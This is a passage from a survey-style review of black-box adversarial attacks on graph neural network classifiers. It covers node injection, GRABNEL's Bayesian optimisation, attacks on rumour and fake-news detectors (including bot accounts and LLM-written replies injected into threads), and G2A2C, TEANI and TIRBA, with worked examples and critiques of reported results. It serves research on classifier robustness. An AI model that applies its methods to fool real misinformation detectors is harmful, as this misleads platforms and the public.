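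Suppose also that in the current direction these three pairs have weights of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.52, and the pair with b has a weight of 0, which keeps the original link. As the multiplier λ grows, the pair with a flips first, at about λ = 0.77. The sum is then 61 and the class is still 0. The pair with c flips at about 0.91, which raises the sum to 75 and changes the class. A binary search finds this point, and the attacker can drop the link to d, leaving three links.

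Next the attacker tests a nearby direction in which a and c have swapped weights. The one-query test compares the two directions at equal p, the quantity the attack minimises. It queries a graph in which the pair with c has flipped and the pair with a is exactly at the threshold. The class is 1 with or without the link to a, so the test favours the new direction. Along that direction the pair with c flips first, and the class changes at once, at λ = 0.77. The final graph has two new edges, from x to b and from x to c. A real step would average 100 of these tests, which is excessive for a problem with 16 possible sets of links but reasonable for one with 2^90.

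The starting link affects the outcome. If the attacker had attached x to a instead, no single flip would have changed the label, and the best result would have been two flips and a total of three links. If the classifier's threshold had been 50 instead of 62, attaching x to b, but not to a, would have changed the label without any search.

### Adding nodes one at a time

Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that injects nodes one at a time instead of all together. In a 30-node graph, the attacker then considers about 30 possible links at a time instead of 90. The attacker can also stop as soon as the label changes, which may leave part of the node budget unused.

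Adding nodes in sequence makes each search smaller, but with labels alone, the searches before the last one provide almost no guidance. Suppose the threshold in the example were 100. No choice of links for x reaches it, since linking x to all four nodes gives only 91, so every query about x returns class 0. The attacker then has to add a second node without knowing which of x's links helped. An attacker who saw confidence values could keep the links that brought the graph closest to the boundary.

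### Success rates

The success rates below cover the 10% and 15% budgets.

| Dataset | Success rate of node injection |
|---|---|
| COIL-DEL | 48–64% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 28–54% |
| NCI1 | 41–63% |

The attack therefore works on a substantial share of graphs in all three datasets, although in the weakest setting it fails on more than two thirds of the IMDB-BINARY graphs. The IMDB-BINARY rates are also the least precise, because they come from only about 77 graphs. Sampling error alone gives each of them a margin of around ten percentage points either way, compared with five or six points for the other two datasets, which have more than 300 graphs each.

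In another experiment on COIL-DEL, Zhou and colleagues used a heuristic to choose the new nodes' features. Success rates ranged from about 52% to 72%, with 544 to 823 queries. The highest rate was eight percentage points above the best result in the main experiment. An improvement is plausible on this dataset because its features are coordinates, which give an attacker more freedom than a constant feature does.

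Kohli and Sikdar offer some indirect evidence on whether to attach injected nodes at random or to the highest-degree nodes. They injected five nodes into molecular graphs and measured the error of a GIN that predicts a number, such as solubility, instead of a class. Links weighted by the existing nodes' degrees caused a larger error than random links on all five datasets, but the difference was often slight (1.614 versus 1.610 on ZINC). Their links also had fractional weights and could reach every node in the graph, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a single starting link to a hub.

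### How much the search contributes

The success rate for the whole attack includes labels that change because the attacker has added nodes and labels that change because the search has found a good set of links. The "Pred Change" column in Zhou and colleagues' results makes it possible to separate the two, because it counts the graphs whose prediction changed on insertion.

On IMDB-BINARY with 10% new nodes, the attack succeeded on 21 graphs, a success rate of 28%, which implies about 75 target graphs. Insertion alone changed the label of 14 of these targets, or roughly 19%. The search then succeeded on seven of the remaining 61 or so, about one in nine, which added another 9 percentage points to the success rate.

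This is a weak result for an optimiser that uses far more queries than the insertion does. An attacker who attached two nodes and made only one query would have had two thirds of the successes. The proportion may differ in other settings, and IMDB-BINARY may be an unfavourable case for the optimisation in general. The steps after the initial search also did little on this dataset in the edge-flipping attack.

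Even the remaining seven successes may not be due to the optimisation. A random attacker with the same number of queries, trying a new random set of links each time, would show how many successes to expect by chance. Zhou and colleagues did not run this baseline. Mu and colleagues ran one of this kind, though its low score on COIL-DEL is hard to explain.

The omission matters because repeated guessing could work well. If every random insertion had an independent 19% chance of changing the label, ten attempts would succeed on 88% of graphs. The true figure is lower because the attempts are not independent (graphs near the decision boundary will change label repeatedly, while others never will), but it could still exceed 28%.

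Research on node classifiers also suggests that random injection is a hard baseline to beat. In one test, Kohli and Sikdar injected nodes equal to 5% of Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. Random injection lowered the accuracy of a simple GNN by 33 percentage points. Four published injection attacks lowered it by between 10 and 28 points, and only Kohli and Sikdar's own attack, at 42 points, did better than random injection. Random injection had an advantage over the published attacks because it could give links fractional weights. Still, the test shows that a large drop in accuracy is not enough to establish that an attack chose its links well.

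### Figures that do not fit

Several of the published numbers are inconsistent. The most serious case is IMDB-BINARY, where Zhou and colleagues report that the attack changes between 104 and 192 edges on average. An average graph in that dataset has 20 nodes, so adding 10% new nodes gives the attacker two nodes and 40 possible links, and adding 15% gives three nodes and 60 possible links. Even an attack that used every possible link would change far fewer than 104 edges.

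The swapped dataset statistics do not explain this, because even a graph with COIL-DEL's average of 21.54 nodes allows only about 46 to 70 links. Zhou and colleagues did not confuse the two datasets' results either, since 21 successes at a 28% success rate fits the 77 target graphs of IMDB-BINARY and not the 304 of COIL-DEL.

If edges were counted twice, once for each of their two entries in the adjacency matrix, correcting for this would reduce 192 only to 96. Mistakenly including the graph's original edges, which average 96.53, could explain the 104 but not the 192. Larger graphs offer more links, since the number grows with the square of the graph's size, but a graph needs about 32 nodes before a 10% budget provides 104 links, and the attacker would have to use all of them. Graph size could therefore explain the reported averages only if the successful attacks were concentrated in unusually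 large graphs.

On NCI1, the figures for highest-degree attachment at 15% are inconsistent with each other, so that row cannot be used to compare the two ways of attaching nodes. The inconsistency also raises some doubt about the whole NCI1 range.

The attack may still work despite these problems, because its success rates could be right even if the edge counts are wrong. But the edge counts are the only evidence of how conspicuous the altered graphs are, so we don't know whether the attack on IMDB-BINARY needs to link each new node to a few other nodes or to almost all of them. Zhou and colleagues have released their code, and a rerun that logged every added edge would show which is true.

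### Whether injection is the weaker attack

Zhou and colleagues' case for injection is compatible with Mu and colleagues' objections to fake nodes, since an attack can be both weaker and easier to carry out. The objections, about placement and the inability to delete edges, concern the attack's strength, while the case for injection concerns what an outsider can actually do.

The success rates on the shared datasets support the claim that injection is weaker. Mu and colleagues limit the share of node pairs that may change, while Zhou and colleagues limit the number of new nodes, but at the 10% setting the two budgets come to almost the same number of edges for an average graph.

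| Dataset | Edge flips allowed at a budget of 0.2 | Success | Links available with 10% new nodes | With 15% | Success, both budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-DEL | 44 | 92% | 44 | 66 | 48–64% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 37 | 82% | 40 | 60 | 28–54% |
| NCI1 | 86 | 89% | 90 | 120 | 41–63% |

The link counts use the average graph size rounded to a whole number of nodes and the number of new nodes rounded down. The match at 10% follows from the definitions, because a fifth of all pairs is about 0.1 × N², and so is the number of links between N old nodes and 0.1 × N new ones. In an average COIL-DEL graph, the edge-flipping attacker may change any 44 of about 221 pairs. The injecting attacker's 44 links are in fixed positions, but each new node also adds its own vector to the pool, which an edge flip cannot do.

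Even with that extra effect, the best injection results are 26 to 28 percentage points below those for edge flipping. A shortage of queries does not seem to explain the gap. On COIL-DEL, the edge-flipping attack's initial search reached 89% with 175 queries, while injection with the feature heuristic used at least three times as many and reached 72% at most. The comparison is approximate because the two groups ran their experiments separately.

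Mu and colleagues' point about deletion does not explain why injection does worse than edge flipping. If it did, the gap should be widest where deletions made up the largest share of the edge-flipping attack's changes. By their count, that share was 59% on IMDB-BINARY, 42% on COIL-DEL and only 8% on NCI1, yet the best injection result trails the edge-flipping result by 28, 28 and 26 points respectively. An attacker who can only add edges should have lost very little on NCI1. A more likely cause is that the injecting attacker cannot add edges between existing nodes, or that the frozen features suit the attack badly.

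An attacker who can choose any features for an injected node can also partly imitate a deletion. In the ring of 20 nodes from the first section, each node has the value 3 after one round. Deleting the edge between two neighbours lowers both to 2. Attaching a new node with feature −1 to both has the same effect on them, because it cancels one of the messages each receives. The imitation fails in the next round because the two old nodes still exchange messages, so each ends up with 8, compared with 5 after a real deletion. Zhou and colleagues' attacker could not use this method on IMDB-BINARY, where every feature is 1, or on NCI1, where a feature is a type of atom.

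The objection about placement is stronger, since a badly placed node in the four-node example needed an extra link. But an attacker who knows the graph can choose the attachment point, as in Zhou and colleagues' highest-degree version. In a social network, this works only if the user with the most connections accepts a link from a stranger.

### Whether it is the more realistic attack

Most researchers who work on injection agree with Zhou and colleagues that adding nodes is more realistic than changing existing structure. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, called such changes "infeasible in most real-world applications". *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* argues that attackers often lack the authority to alter a graph's connections. Liu, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Query-Based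 and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, describe injection as "more practical and flexible". Kohli and Sikdar give the examples of social networks, citation graphs and recommendation systems, where an attacker can create a fake account but usually cannot modify existing users or their relationships.

These are premises of papers that propose injection attacks, so their agreement is weak evidence. The reasoning is sound for the systems the papers cover, though, and part of it appears in Mu and colleagues' own threat model, which excludes closing legitimate accounts and editing personal information because both are hard for an attacker. Links between two legitimate accounts are likewise hard to change. An attacker might provoke two strangers into interacting, but could not choose dozens of such pairs and control each one.

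The argument for injection assumes that other people own parts of the graph, which is true of few graph classification tasks. Whoever submits a molecule to a classifier controls all of it and can change a bond as easily as add an atom. The author of a program can also rewrite any call in it. In these cases, the attacker is constrained by the need to keep the altered object working. This may favour injection for programs, since adding unused functions doesn't break them, but it gives no reason to prefer injection for molecules.

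The three test datasets don't represent the situation that motivates the attack very well. In COIL-DEL, the edges come from a triangulation of points in an image. Adding a point would change some of the edges between the old points, so a graph with new nodes and all its old edges may not correspond to any image. Edge flipping has the same problem. In IMDB-BINARY, a new actor in a film would be linked to everyone else in the cast, but the search can link the new node to any set of actors. The Reddit discussion threads would represent the social setting better, but the attacker would still have less freedom than the search assumes, because each new account can link only to users whose comments it answers.

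### Use in later work

Later researchers have made little use of the attack. Kohli and Sikdar mention it in one sentence of their survey of earlier work, where they describe it as extending node injection to graph classification using only labels. They do not use it as a baseline. Because they consider injection underexplored on graph-level tasks, they compare their method with published attacks only on node classification.

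Kohli and Sikdar's experiments overlap with Zhou and colleagues' on one dataset, IMDB-BINARY, and both groups attacked a GIN. The results are not comparable, because Kohli and Sikdar report the classifier's accuracy after the attack, use weighted links and let the attacker see internal embeddings. They also left random injection out of their graph classification tests, though they included it for node classification and regression. How well random injection performs against a graph classifier with the same number of queries has therefore not been measured.

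## An attack that sees confidence values (GRABNEL, 2021)

Wan and colleagues designed GRABNEL for an attacker who sees confidence values. Such an attacker can tell when an edit brings the label closer to changing, and can build on that edit. GRABNEL can flip, rewire or swap edges, and it can inject nodes.

GRABNEL uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for maximising a function that is impractical to evaluate many times. The optimiser fits a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far and uses it to choose the next input to try. GRABNEL maximises the attack loss, the measure of progress from the first section. This loss is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class, and it rises above zero when the label changes.

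### Predicting the loss of a graph

To predict the loss of a graph without querying the classifier on it, the attacker first turns the graph into a list of numbers with the Weisfeiler-Lehman procedure. Each node starts with a label, such as its type of atom. In each round, every node gets a new label that encodes its old label and those of its neighbours. The list records how often each label occurs in the graph. Wan and colleagues ran a single round. If all nodes start with the same label, the list then gives only the number of nodes with one neighbour, two neighbours and so on.

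The surrogate is a linear regression that predicts the loss from a weighted count of each label. A set of graphs may contain far more distinct labels than the attacker has query results, and an ordinary regression would fit noise. Wan and colleagues therefore used a sparse Bayesian version. This version starts with each weight assumed to be close to zero, and it estimates from the data how far each one may be from zero. Labels that don't help to predict the loss end up with weights near zero. The regression also gives an uncertainty for each prediction.

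The attacker ranks unqueried graphs by expected improvement, the average amount by which a graph would beat the best loss so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If the best loss so far is −1.4, a graph with a predicted loss of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.20. A graph with a worse predicted loss of −1.5 but a standard deviation of 0.6 scores nearly as high, at 0.19, because it has a fair chance of being much better than predicted.

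A genetic algorithm searches for the graphs with the highest scores. It starts with 50 random edits and 50 mutations of the three best graphs queried so far. A mutation keeps one end of the edited node pair and replaces the other. The search runs for ten rounds of mutation and selection, using only the surrogate, without querying the victim. The attacker then queries the victim on the five best candidates and refits the regression.

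The attack proceeds in stages because searching for many edits at once would be too hard with the surrogate. In each stage, the attacker considers only graphs that differ from the current one by a single edit. If no edit changes the label before the stage's queries run out, the attacker keeps the edit that raised the loss most and starts the next stage from the resulting graph. A later stage can reverse an earlier edit. Staging also makes the genetic search less important on small graphs. A 30-node graph has only 435 possible single flips, fewer than the 500 evaluations the genetic search may use, so the attacker could score them all.

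### One stage with small numbers

Take a path of six nodes, numbered 1 to 6, and the simplified GIN from the earlier examples, whose pooled sum is the total of (number of neighbours + 1)² over all nodes. Suppose the classifier computes the attack loss as (sum − 70)/10. The attacker queries the original path and three random edits:

| Edit | Nodes with 1, 2 and 3 neighbours | Pooled sum | Confidence in the correct class | Attack loss |
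|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 0 | 44 | 0.93 | −2.6 |
| Delete 2–3 | 4, 2, 0 | 34 | 0.97 | −3.6 |
| Add 1–6 | 0, 6, 0 | 54 | 0.83 | −1.6 |
| Add 1–3 | 1, 4, 1 | 56 | 0.80 | −1.4 |

A linear formula fits all four results:

predicted loss = −1.6 − 0.5 × (nodes with one neighbour) + 0.7 × (nodes with three neighbours)

The best edit so far adds the edge 1–3. A mutation can replace node 1 with node 5, giving the edge 3–5. Adding this edge would give two nodes with one neighbour and two with three, so the formula predicts a loss of −1.2. The attacker queries this graph and gets the predicted loss. No single edit gives a higher loss, so the attacker commits to 3–5 at the end of the stage. In the next stage, adding 2–5 raises the sum to 74 and the loss to 0.4, which changes the label. All five graphs queried in the first stage have the same label, so the attacker could not have ranked them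 by label alone.

The formula is exact here because this classifier's loss depends only on how many nodes have each number of neighbours. A trained GIN is not linear, and its later rounds use information that one Weisfeiler-Lehman round misses. For example, the surrogate gives the same score to adding edge 2–4 to the path as to adding edge 2–5, because both produce the same counts. The surrogate can still be useful, since it only has to rank small changes to one graph.

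### The query allowance

For most datasets, Wan and colleagues capped the number of edits at 3% of n², where n is the number of nodes, and allowed 40 queries per permitted edit. A 20-node graph therefore gets at most 12 edits and 480 queries, and the attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

| Dataset | Average nodes | Average edges | Edits allowed | Edits as a share of edges | Queries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
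| IMDB-M | 13.0 | 65.9 | 5 | 8% | 200 |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 72.8 | 45 | 62% | 1,800 |
| COLLAB | 74.5 | 2,457.8 | 166 | 7% | 6,640 |

The allowances are for a graph of average size. IMDB-M is a three-genre version of the film-actor dataset, PROTEINS contains graphs of protein structures, and COLLAB contains networks of scientific collaborators. Wan and colleagues capped queries at 20,000 per graph, a limit that graphs reach at about 130 nodes.

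The budget is less than a third of Mu and colleagues' default, but on PROTEINS it still lets the attacker change more than half as many edges as an average graph has.

### Results for edge flips

These results, like those of Mu and colleagues, date from 2021 and are a historical baseline. The main victim models were GIN and the graph convolutional network (GCN), a 2017 architecture. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

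| Attack | GCN, IMDB-M | GCN, PROTEINS | GCN, COLLAB | GIN, IMDB-M | GIN, PROTEINS | GIN, COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 71.7 | 79.7 | 48.9 | 70.5 | 80.8 |
| Random search | 47.4 | 19.5 | 67.0 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 73.0 |
| Genetic search on the victim | 47.8 | 14.9 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 15.5 | 72.3 |
| White-box gradient | 39.3 | 50.6 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 11.9 | 54.0 |
| GRABNEL | 45.2 | 10.8 | 35.4 | 38.2 | 10.7 | 57.3 |

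The attack targets only graphs that the victim classified correctly, so its success rate can be calculated from these figures. For the GCN, it is 85% on PROTEINS, 56% on COLLAB and about 10% on IMDB-M. Random search alone reached 73% on PROTEINS, so much of the success there comes from the large budget. On COLLAB, where the attacker could change a far smaller share of the edges, random search reached 16%.

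GRABNEL often matched the white-box gradient attack, which adds or deletes edges according to gradients calculated from the victim's weights. Each attack left the victim with the lower accuracy in three of the six comparisons, although some gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. The gradient attack did badly against the GCN on PROTEINS. Wan and colleagues note that gradients can be misleading because they describe the effect of a very small change, whereas adding or deleting an edge is a large change.

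On REDDIT-MULTI-5K, a set of large, sparse discussion graphs, Wan and colleagues set a tighter budget of 3% of the existing edges. GRABNEL reduced GIN's accuracy from 48.4% to 29.3%, while random search reduced it only to 42.8%. This is stronger evidence for the method than the PROTEINS result because random edits rarely succeeded.

### How much the surrogate contributes

Wan and colleagues also tested the attack without its surrogate. This version, SequentialRandom, tries random single edits in each stage and keeps the one that raises the loss most. It still needs confidence values to compare the edits.

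| Victim and dataset | Random search | SequentialRandom | GRABNEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, IMDB-M | 47.4 | 46.2 | 45.2 |
| GCN, PROTEINS | 19.5 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| GCN, COLLAB | 67.0 | 49.8 | 35.4 |
| Graph U-Net, PROTEINS | 75.0 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

On PROTEINS, the simpler attack did as well as GRABNEL against the GCN, so all of the gain over random search there came from working in stages, committing to one edit at a time. On COLLAB, the stages lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, and the surrogate lowered it by another 14. The surrogate without stages was less effective than the two together.

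The surrogate matters more when the attacker can make only a few edits. On PROTEINS, with edits limited to 0.1% of n² (about one edit in an average graph), GRABNEL lowered the GCN's accuracy to 52.6% and SequentialRandom to 60.5%. On images of digits converted to graphs, both versions eventually succeeded every time, but GRABNEL needed an average of 1.84 edge swaps and SequentialRandom needed 2.54.

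Wan and colleagues also found random search very strong when they repeated an experiment by Dai and colleagues on small synthetic graphs. They allowed up to 400 queries, whereas the random baseline in the original experiment made only one query per graph. This supports the concern that Zhou and colleagues' injection attack needs to be compared with a random baseline that makes the same number of queries.

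### Injecting accounts into Twitter threads

Wan and colleagues tested node injection on a GCN that classifies rumours on Twitter. Each graph is a cascade, made up of an original tweet and its retweets and replies. Each node represents a tweet and the account that posted it. Each graph is labelled by whether fact-checkers judged the rumour true, false or mixed. Wan and colleagues removed cascades with fewer than five nodes and balanced the three classes, which left 4,746 graphs.

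The GRABNEL paper ruled out changes to existing accounts and tweets as impractical. The attacker could add new accounts equal to at most 5% of the existing nodes, and each new account could have no more links than the average existing node. If each retweet or reply has a single parent, the cascade is a tree and this average is just under two.

The attacker does not search for the new nodes' features. Wan and colleagues set them by fixed rules meant to imitate a bot account that joins the thread late:

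| Feature | Value for an injected account |
|---|---|
| Topic of the rumour | Same as the rest of the thread |
| Date of the tweet | Latest in the thread |
| Account age, followers, accounts followed | Lowest in the thread |
| Verified, retweeted | Lowest in the thread, counting "no" as lower than "yes" |
| Engagement | Median of the thread |

These rules are more realistic than letting the attacker choose every feature, but they don't always give the injected account the features of a new one. For example, if the youngest account in a thread is three years old, the injected account is also three years old.

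GRABNEL reduced the classifier's effectiveness by about a third. Wan and colleagues plotted the results as success rates, so this probably means that about one in three correctly classified threads changed label. Random search also did reasonably well, which they attribute to the small size of most cascades. In a 15-node thread, one new account with one link and fixed features can attach in only 15 ways, so a random search soon tries them all, and an attacker who sees only labels could do the same.

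Wan and colleagues don't say how they round the 5% limit for such threads. Five per cent of 15 nodes is less than one, so rounding down would allow no new accounts. But random search succeeded on small cascades, which suggests that the attacker could always add at least one.

The experiment fits the argument for node injection better than the datasets Zhou and colleagues used, and a new account's retweet or reply does not change whether the rumour is true. But the attack seems to have been untargeted, so getting the classifier to relabel a true rumour as mixed would count as a success. Someone spreading a false rumour wants the classifier to label it true, and the overall figure doesn't show how often that happened.

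### Where the new accounts attach

In the successful attacks on Twitter threads, the new accounts attached to peripheral nodes and almost never to the original tweet. By contrast, one version of Zhou and colleagues' attack starts from the node with the most neighbours.

Wan and colleagues connect this finding with theoretical work showing that some graph filters are less sensitive to changes at high-degree nodes. A GCN divides a message between two nodes by the square root of the product of their degrees, after adding 1 to each degree. Suppose an original tweet has 50 replies. If a new account attaches to the original tweet, the account's message has a weight of 1/√(52 × 2), or about 0.10. If the account attaches to one of the replies instead, the weight is 1/√(3 × 2), or about 0.41, so the reply changes about four times as much as the original tweet would. A link to the original tweet would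 spread the change to more nodes in later rounds, but in a weaker form.

Pooling may add to the effect. The GCN that Wan and colleagues describe uses maximum pooling, so one strongly altered node can change the pooled vector even if the rest of the thread is unchanged. GIN doesn't divide by degree and usually pools by sum, which makes a well-connected node a more attractive target.

The evidence for a preference is weak, however. Wan and colleagues based the finding on a qualitative look at successful examples and didn't compare it with random placement, which would also favor peripheral nodes because almost all nodes in a large cascade are peripheral. In a 50-node thread, a new account that picks one node at random would choose the original tweet only 2% of the time. They also found that altered edges tended to lie close together in other datasets, and they supported this with an experiment.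 Limiting new edges on PROTEINS to nodes at most two steps apart did not weaken the attack.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors*, tested placement directly by injecting posts into trees that show how a news item spread, with the item as the root. The table gives the share of items that each classifier got wrong after the attack.

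| Dataset | Classifier | Attached to the root | Attached at random | Attached by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politifact | GCN | 79% | 37% | 84% |
| Politifact | GraphSAGE | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| Politifact | GAT | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| Gossipcop | GCN | 82% | 39% | 84% |
| Gossipcop | GraphSAGE | 63% | 61% | 68% |
| Gossipcop | GAT | 56% | 62% | 70% |

Attaching posts to the root was about twice as effective as random placement against the GCN, the type of network that Wan and colleagues attacked. Placement mattered much less for the other two networks, GraphSAGE and the graph attention network (GAT). The two experiments use different features, labels and budgets, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that peripheral attachment is not a general rule, even for GCNs.

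### Later attacks on fake-news classifiers

Zhu and colleagues' attack, GAFSI, doesn't query the victim. The attacker trains substitute classifiers and uses their gradients to choose which accounts post, where the new posts attach and which existing posts they copy. In the experiments, the substitutes and the victims used the same training split, so the attacker had data that an outsider might not have. The budget was also much larger than in Wan and colleagues' test, since the attacker could add as many posts as there were people who had originally shared the item.

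On fake news in the Gossipcop dataset, GAFSI raised the GCN's error rate from 2% to 85%, while randomly chosen accounts left it at 2%. Random injection is therefore not always a strong baseline. However, the random posts were empty, which may have made them less effective against classifiers that use a post's text.

*Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection under the Black-Box Evasion Setting* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents HMIA-LLM, an attack that adds replies written by a large language model and needs neither a substitute model nor access to the victim's internals. *SINCon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and reports another test of it. The language model writes a sentence on the same broad topic as the original post but with as little similarity in meaning as possible. The attacker attaches it to the message with the highest influence score, which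 depends on how many connections the message and its neighbours have. The attacker repeats these steps until the classifier labels the thread a non-rumour or 50 messages have been added.

By this description, the attack needs only labels from the victim. It uses them to decide when to stop, whereas Zhou and colleagues use them to guide the search for better links. Zhang and colleagues tested three undefended classifiers, whose accuracy fell from 87–93% to 49–76% when the attacker prepared the messages against the victim itself. The attack targets only rumours, which make up about half of each dataset. If the accuracy covers both classes, a fall to 49% means that the classifier missed nearly all the rumours it had previously detected. Fifty messages are about 5% of an average thread in these datasets, but they could far outnumber the original posts in a small one.

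The strongest evidence that a few injected nodes can be enough to change a prediction comes from *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024). Graph transformers let each node exchange information with every other node, not only its neighbours. The attack was white-box, meaning that the attacker had the model's weights. The attacker added real users from other threads rather than inventing features, and the result had to remain a valid tree of retweets. Changing 2% of the edges, roughly one to three retweets in threads of average size in the two datasets, could halve a model's accuracy.

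The gradient attack usually did much better than a random search with the same number of model evaluations. Changing the architecture didn't reliably improve robustness. A GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers, though one transformer, SAN, was surprisingly robust. Foth and colleagues ran each attack on 50 test graphs with four random seeds, so small differences between models mean little.

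These results weaken an argument in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023), which calls attacks on propagation graphs infeasible because the attacker would need many users and simple outlier checks would catch them. A few users can be enough, at least for an attacker who has the model's weights. The results don't show whether outlier checks would catch them.

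That paper instead uses reinforcement learning to control several groups of malicious accounts in one large graph of users and posts, where each news item is a node. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (Zeng, Peng and Li, 2025) extended this approach by letting the accounts engage with related posts as well as the target. The attacker doesn't know the victim's parameters, and the attack was on average 16.71% more effective than earlier ones. Both papers attack the classification of a single node, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well such attacks work on classifiers that label a whole thread. When Zhu and colleagues adapted the 2023 attack to propagation trees, the GCN misclassified only 5% of fake Gossipcop items, although the adapted version used empty posts and random placement.

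Research on manipulated discussions has since expanded beyond single threads. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that insert real comments from other discussions, and reinforcement learning methods that train bots to choose when to interact over a long campaign. *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors* describes an attack on training that injects nodes into propagation trees as a hidden trigger, so that the detector fails on chosen rumours but still performs well overall.

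## Choosing the features of injected nodes by query

In both GRABNEL's Twitter experiment and the attack by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker chooses the features of the new nodes before the first query. Zhou and colleagues list the search for better features first in their future work. Some attacks on node classifiers already use queries to find better features, but the four main ones, G2A2C, TEANI, TIRBA and QUGIA, all need class scores, so a label-only attacker could not run them as published.

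Good features can make a very small injection effective. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021), an attacker with access to the model optimised a new node for each target and connected it to that target with a single edge. The classifier then mislabelled 95% of the nodes on Citeseer, a citation network, and 100% on a Reddit graph.

### Learning features and links together (G2A2C)

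*Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the attack GA2C, and *Let Graph be the Go Board* (2022) presents its later version, G2A2C. The attack uses reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward.

One part of the network takes the target's surroundings as input and generates binary features for a new node. A second part then links the new node to the graph, one edge at a time. It can link to any node but favours the target's neighbours. After each edge, the attacker queries the classifier. The reward is the rise in the target's loss, which is the negative log of the probability the classifier gives to its original prediction. If an edge lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the reward is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. The attacker also receives a bonus if the label changes.

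Ju and colleagues tested the learned features and learned links separately and together. The table shows a GCN's accuracy (%) after the attacker injected up to three nodes per target.

| Features | Links | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| Random | Random | 80.2 | 69.1 | 77.2 |
| Learned | Random | 75.8 | 63.1 | 70.9 |
| Random | Learned | 76.3 | 64.4 | 71.5 |
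| Learned | Learned | 57.1 | 51.8 | 52.8 |

On Cora, learned features or learned links alone lowered accuracy by five or six points, but the two together lowered it by 24. Part of the gap may be because the attacker trained the two parts to work together, which puts each at a disadvantage when used alone. Even so, the result suggests that freezing the features, as in Zhou and colleagues' attack, makes a search over links much less effective.

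In another version, Ju and colleagues based the reward on accuracy, so adding an edge gave no reward unless it changed the label. This version lowered accuracy to 71.3% on Cora, 56.4% on Citeseer and 59.8% on Pubmed. It kept about three quarters of the full attack's effect on Citeseer and Pubmed, but only 42% on Cora. The test is almost, but not fully, label-only feature optimisation. The part of the network that predicts future rewards takes the victim's class probabilities as input, and Ju and colleagues don't mention changing it for the accuracy-based version.

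Ju and colleagues do not report the number of queries, but it must be large. Training stops only after 100 epochs without an improvement in test accuracy, and measuring that accuracy requires attacking all 1,000 test nodes. If the attacker measures it after every epoch, those 100 epochs alone take at least 100,000 queries, or 100 per test node.

### Adding one feature at a time (TEANI) and aiming at another class (TIRBA)

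*Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents TEANI, which attaches the new node directly to the target instead of searching for links. The policy adds the node's features one by one, and the attacker queries the classifier after each. The reward is again the change in loss, with a bonus if the attack succeeds. The policy therefore learns which feature helped, whereas G2A2C chooses all the features at once and receives no reward until it adds an edge. With at most ten non-zero features, TEANI raised a GCN's error rate on Cora above 40%.

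TIRBA, from *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (July 2026), also links the new node to the target and uses the change in loss as its reward. It narrows the search by aiming at the class with the second-highest score. The attacker averages the features of accessible nodes assigned to that class and pushes the new node's features towards the average. Removing this guidance weakened the attack more than removing any other component.

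The table shows the percentage of nodes that a GCN misclassified when the attacker could add one node with one edge per target.

| Experiment | Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEANI's | None | 18.4 | 28.7 | 14.1 |
| TEANI's | Random | 19.5 | 31.1 | 15.7 |
| TEANI's | G2A2C | 36.3 | 49.4 | 34.8 |
| TEANI's | TEANI | 59.7 | 64.2 | 47.6 |
| TIRBA's | None | 19.8 | 31.6 | 21.5 |
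| TIRBA's | Random | 23.7 | 37.0 | 22.8 |
| TIRBA's | G2A2C | 33.1 | 53.7 | 35.2 |
| TIRBA's | TIRBA | 63.8 | 74.0 | 58.9 |

These rates include nodes that the classifier got wrong before the attack. If those nodes stayed misclassified, TEANI changed about 51% of the correct predictions on Cora and TIRBA changed about 55%. The TIRBA experiments did not include TEANI, so there is no direct comparison of the two attacks.

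TIRBA's feature budget is meant to limit the number of non-zero features, but it may not do so. The features come from a sigmoid function, whose output is always above zero, and the training penalty limits only their sum. The method as described has no rounding step, so a new node could have small values for hundreds of features, unlike any real node in Cora, where features are binary.

In the TIRBA experiments on Pubmed, random injection raised the GCN's error rate from 23.7% to 62.8%, which was more than half of the increase TIRBA produced by raising it to 88.8%. When Ju and colleagues injected one random node per target on the same dataset, accuracy didn't change. Their random node could attach anywhere in a graph of 19,717 nodes, which may explain the difference if the TIRBA baseline always attached to the target. A random baseline is informative only if its nodes can attach in the same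 positions as the attack's nodes.

Neither paper gives a query count. *Cluster Attack* (2021), another query-based injection attack on node classifiers, was tested with different query limits. With four fake nodes, its success rate on Cora and Citeseer fell as the limit decreased, though it still performed well when the limit was only slightly lower.

### QUGIA step by step

Liu and colleagues' attack, QUGIA, needs no trained policy. It tries to cause as many errors as possible across the whole test set, so it can choose convenient targets. For each new node, the attacker follows these steps:

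1. Pick as the target the test node with the most neighbours in the test set.
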